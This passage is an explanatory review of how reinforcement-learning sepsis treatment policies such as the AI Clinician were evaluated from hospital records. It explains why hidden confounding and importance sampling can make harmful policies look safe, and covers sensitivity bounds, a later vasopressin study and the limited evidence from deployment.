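Another check by Komorowski and colleagues showed how much their result depended on the clustering. They kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' action probabilities from 500 different clusterings. The lower bound on the AI policy exceeded the upper bound on the clinicians' policy in 66.4 percent of cases. The other third did not support the published conclusion. They anticipated criticism of their model selection by arguing that it discards models with low estimates, but discarding those models favours those with estimates that are high by chance.

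### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose that a large group of patients have identical records, so they are all in the same state of the MDP. Half of them look sicker to the doctor at the bedside, and doctors give these patients a drug more often:

| Patients | Share | Given the drug | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look sicker | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
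| Look better | 50% | 20% | 95% | 90% |

The drug helps both kinds of patient. Treating everyone would save 77.5 percent of patients, treating nobody would save 70 percent, and the doctors' practice saves 74.5 percent.

In the records, however, most treated patients were the sicker ones, and only 67 percent of the treated survived, compared with 82 percent of the untreated. A planner who estimates transitions from these frequencies concludes that 82 percent of patients would survive without the drug. The planner would therefore expect a policy of never treating to raise survival by 7.5 percentage points over the doctors' policy, when it would actually lower survival by 4.5 points.

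Importance sampling is wrong for the same reason. Half of all patients went untreated, so the estimated probability of withholding the drug is 0.5, and each untreated patient gets a weight of 2. Weights of 5 for untreated patients who looked sicker and 1.25 for those who looked better would give the true 70 percent, but nobody can calculate them without knowing how each patient looked. The check on weights described earlier doesn't reveal the error, because the wrong weights still average exactly 1.

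With 100 records, 50 of them untreated, the 95 percent lower bound on the survival rate for "never treat" is typically about 73 percent. This is already above the true rate, but still too low for "never treat" to replace the doctors' policy. The bound rises to about 79 percent with 1,000 records and almost 82 percent with 100,000, so more data make a harmful policy more certain to pass. An L1 ball around the recorded frequencies has the same problem. The true probabilities are 0.24 from its center, and its radius at $\delta=0.05$ drops below that after about 130 untreated patients.

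Copying the baseline, which gave much protection in other settings, is impossible here because the records omit what the doctors knew about which half of the patients needed the drug more. A policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies would give the drug to a random half and save 73.8 percent of all patients, slightly fewer than the doctors saved.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how such evaluations go wrong five months before the AI Clinician appeared. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal worked on both. The paper evaluates its own policy rather than the AI Clinician's, but the design is very similar, with 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, 4-hour steps, 750 clusters and the same kind of 25 actions.

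Their policy always recommends a single action in each state, so a patient has a non-zero importance weight only if the doctors gave the recommended treatment at every step. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients met this condition. At this cohort's death rate of 21 percent, an estimate from 25 patients has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

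The AI Clinician avoided zero weights by choosing the recommended action with probability 0.99 and some other action with probability 0.01. But if the 1 percent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one departure from the recommendation makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common action would. Patients whose doctors agreed with the policy at almost every step will then dominate the estimate.

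Gottesman and colleagues randomly split the data 50 times and compared their learned policy with the doctors' policy, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy appeared best under one estimator, which combines a model with importance sampling. Under another, which uses no model, it lost that advantage, and never treating anyone appeared best. The untreated patients were at lower risk to begin with, like the untreated group in the drug example.

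Gottesman and colleagues also examined a popular informal argument, also used in the AI Clinician paper, that patients die least often when the dose they received is close to the dose the policy recommends. Plotting mortality against the difference in dose gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point near zero. They got similar curves for random treatment and for no treatment, and for vasopressors the three policies were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses are tiny on the scale of the graph, so the curve mainly shows how sick the patients were.

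Grouping patients into clusters can hide even recorded variables, since two patients in the same cluster may differ in ways that mattered to their doctors. When Gottesman and colleagues reran the clustering from different random starting points, with 100 clusters, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices. The policies can't all be optimal for the same patients unless many of the choices make almost no difference.

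### A reconstruction and its limits

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues were puzzled that, in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models. They did not have the original code at first, so they rebuilt the method using 1-hour steps and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

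Their learned policy also had a much higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, about 40 compared with 15 to 20. Yet for one patient it recommended no treatment for several hours when blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg. Jeter and colleagues blame the evaluation, which gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated differently from the doctors, whether that would have helped or harmed them. Difficult cases can therefore have little effect on a policy's estimated value if the policy disagrees with the doctors on them.

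They also point out that a patient's blood pressure may plummet and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one 4-hour step. The averaged record then shows a patient with normal pressure who was given a vasopressor and did well. The doctor's reason for treating was in the original data, but the preprocessing removed it.

The reconstruction is weaker evidence about the AI Clinician itself. It used sicker patients (40 percent died), a different time step and a newly trained policy, and one patient's chart can't show how often a policy goes wrong. Importance sampling weights depend only on the actions, although Jeter and colleagues write that the highest weight goes to matching actions with good outcomes. Outcomes affect the selection indirectly, because the patients' condition influenced what the doctors did.

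### The reply

In March 2019, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues fairly objected in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a different model trained on a small part of the data could not test the reproducibility of theirs. Another fair objection is that leaving out everyone who didn't receive both treatments removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a treatment at all.

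They explained that the no-drug policy has a high value because the estimate discards patients who received any drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. If it had learned from a bias towards healthy untreated patients, they said, it would mostly recommend no treatment.

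If the 750 states had captured how sick patients were, and enough sick patients had gone untreated, the importance weights would have corrected for the difference between treated and untreated patients. The no-drug estimate therefore shows that the states missed something important or that there were too few comparable patients. The AI policy's value came from the same estimator and the same states, so it could be biased too. The bias could also favour treatment. For example, if doctors gave early vasopressors mainly to patients they judged likely to recover, early vasopressors would look more effective than they are.

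Komorowski and colleagues also tested their transition model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. In the simulation, 22.47 percent died, compared with 22.5 percent in reality. A confounded model would also pass this test. In the drug example, giving the drug to half of the patients under the recorded frequencies yields $0.5\times67+0.5\times82=74.5$ percent survival, which is exactly the doctors' true result. The model fails only when someone uses it to predict survival under a different policy.

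In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action, so the criticism that the policy recommends treatments nobody gives does not hold for about two thirds of the states. These matches are weak evidence about whole courses of treatment, which must match the policy over many steps to receive much weight.

The reply acknowledges that the confidence bounds may be biased, but cites Hanna and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues for the view that bootstrapping is safe enough for healthcare. That view does not address hidden confounding, which can make the bounds false no matter how well the bootstrap works.

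Komorowski and colleagues called their system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and they had also asked for prospective trials in the original paper. Wighton was less cautious in the university's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, writing that the technology had been found to predict the best treatment strategy.

### Limiting the hidden variable's influence

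No method can evaluate a new policy if a hidden variable may influence the old decisions without limit. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, therefore assume a limit and compute the worst case within it. Let $h$ be a patient's recorded history and $u$ and $u'$ two values of the hidden variable. For any two actions $a$ and $a'$, they require

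$$\frac{\pi_B(a\mid h,u)}{\pi_B(a'\mid h,u)}\cdot\frac{\pi_B(a'\mid h,u')}{\pi_B(a\mid h,u')}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma=1$ the hidden variable has no influence. At $\Gamma=2$ the odds of receiving a drug can be at most twice as high for one patient as for another with the same record. For example, one patient might have a 59 percent chance of receiving it and the other a 41 percent chance.

In the drug example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for patients who look sicker and 1 to 4 for the others, so $\Gamma$ is 16. Much weaker confounding is enough to hide the drug's benefit. If doctors treated 60 percent of the sicker-looking patients and 40 percent of the others, $\Gamma$ would be 2.25, and 74 percent of both the treated and the untreated would survive. At any higher $\Gamma$, the drug would look harmful.

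Repeated decisions are far worse. Namkoong and colleagues describe a case in which a hidden variable, present in half of the patients, completely determines the outcome and treatment does nothing. Doctors choose action 1 with probability $\sqrt\Gamma/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)$ if the variable is present and $1/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)$ if it is not. Patients who received action 1 at all $T$ steps are then $\Gamma^{T/2}$ times as likely to have the variable as to lack it. With unlimited data, the estimated success rate of "always action 1" is

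$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}},$$

although the true rate is 50 percent for every policy. With $\Gamma=2$ and ten decisions the estimate is 97 percent, and "always action 0" gets 3 percent. Even at $\Gamma=1.1$, where the doctors' probabilities are 51 and 49 percent, 14 decisions produce estimates of 66 and 34 percent. The AI Clinician's patients had about 14 decisions each.

For this reason, Namkoong and colleagues restrict the confounding to a single known decision. They argue this is realistic when an expert makes one judgement on arrival and the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements.

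The drug example, which has only one decision, shows how the bound works. Half of the patients went untreated and 82 percent of them survived. The unknown is how many of the treated half would have survived without the drug. Compared with the untreated group, the odds of death in this half can be at most $\Gamma$ times as high, so the survival rate for "never treat" is at least

$$0.5\times0.82+0.5\times\frac{0.82}{0.82+0.18\,\Gamma}.$$

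At $\Gamma=2$ this is 75.7 percent, still above the doctors' 74.5. The two are equal at $\Gamma\approx2.24$, which Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity. An analyst would report that "never treat" beats the doctors unless unrecorded impressions can multiply the odds of treatment by more than about 2.24. A doctor who knows how such decisions are made could reply that impressions can easily have that much influence.

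A cruder bound, which divides the whole estimate by $\Gamma$, would no longer support the conclusion at $\Gamma=1.10$. The method of Namkoong and colleagues is tighter because it applies the worst case only to patients who received a different action. When patients differ and outcomes are continuous, it finds the worst case by regression, using a squared error that penalises overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates.

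### How the bounds performed

Namkoong and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator by Oberst and Sontag. A simulated patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. At each of up to five steps, the policy decides whether to use antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 for discharge and −1 for death. Two of the compared policies differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the first step, and giving them is actually better. The hidden variable affects only that first decision.

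When the true confounding was $\Gamma=2$, ordinary importance sampling overestimated the benefit of antibiotics but ranked the policies correctly. The new bounds confirmed the ranking, but the crude bounds were too wide to confirm it. When the true confounding was $\Gamma=5$, the new method supported antibiotics for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the crude bound did so only up to 1.75.

The ranking did reverse in a second simulation, of therapy for children with autism who speak very little. One policy started with language therapy and added a speech device for children who responded slowly, and the other used the device throughout. In one version, the first policy was worse, but when the true $\Gamma$ was 2, ordinary evaluation made it look better. The new lower bound at $\Gamma=2$ showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, where the first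 policy really was better, the method could confirm this for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 4.2.

The guarantee still depends on the true confounding being within the assumed limit. Analysts can't determine the true $\Gamma$ from the records, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing the limit with the people who made the decisions. In the sepsis simulation, an analyst who assumed a $\Gamma$ of 2 when the true value was 5 would have computed an interval with no guarantee, even though the conclusion happened to be right.

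The method also does not cover the AI Clinician's problem, in which doctors may use unrecorded information every four hours. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five confounded decisions would need a new approach, because the optimisation is no longer convex. They add that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps anyway. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for processes without a time limit, but demonstrates them on a gridworld.

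### A vasopressin rule tested in 227 more hospitals

Later work on sepsis has used more hospitals and checked for confounding more carefully. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a single decision, when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

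The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of these patients, and doctors started it in 31 percent. The rule's estimated reward was 31 higher than the doctors', with a 95 percent interval from 15 to 52. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment agreed with the rule. But on 628 held-out patients from the original California hospitals, the interval for the difference in reward ran from −48 to 129.

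Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. This means a hidden confounder could explain the whole association if it made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and reduced the risk of death by the same factor. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect. The records omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, either of which could plausibly matter that much.

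Other checks were mixed. Two tests for associations that should not exist found none. But the association with mortality lost statistical significance when the analysis used 2-hour steps, equal weights for the parts of the reward, or a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. The external validation used patients from other hospitals, but clinicians did not use the rule to treat them, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before bedside use. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

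*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) adds an experiment in which critical care physicians chose treatments for patient cases with AI advice. Experts had rated the possible treatments, so the study could measure without importance sampling whether the advice improved decisions. The estimated value of the AI's recommendations for real patients still came from past records.

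### No documented failure in deployment

No documented case is known in which a deployed policy with a formal safety guarantee did worse than its baseline. The evidence of failure comes from simulations, re-analyses of old records and errors in proofs. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because there have been few deployments in which a failure could have appeared.

The AI Clinician has come closer to use with patients than most such policies. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, the first stage, XP1, showed off-duty doctors in Britain the system's recommendations for batches of patient data. The second stage, XP2, was designed to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the recommendations are shown to doctors to test whether they find the tool acceptable and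 whether it works technically, in preparation for clinical trials. No reports of patient outcomes from either stage have been found. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce their vasopressin model in real clinical settings.

Hospitals have deployed other sepsis software that performed badly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent evaluation in which the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected only 33 percent of cases and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. But that system predicts who has sepsis rather than choosing treatments, and it came with no guarantee relative to a baseline policy.

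If a certified treatment policy caused harm, routine records might not reveal it. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors overrode it would bring back the original problem, since doctors might override it for the patients who looked worst. A randomised trial avoids this, but detecting a rise in mortality from 16.4 to 18.4 percent with 80 percent probability would take about 5,600 patients in each group, far more than a pilot in four units is likely to enrol.
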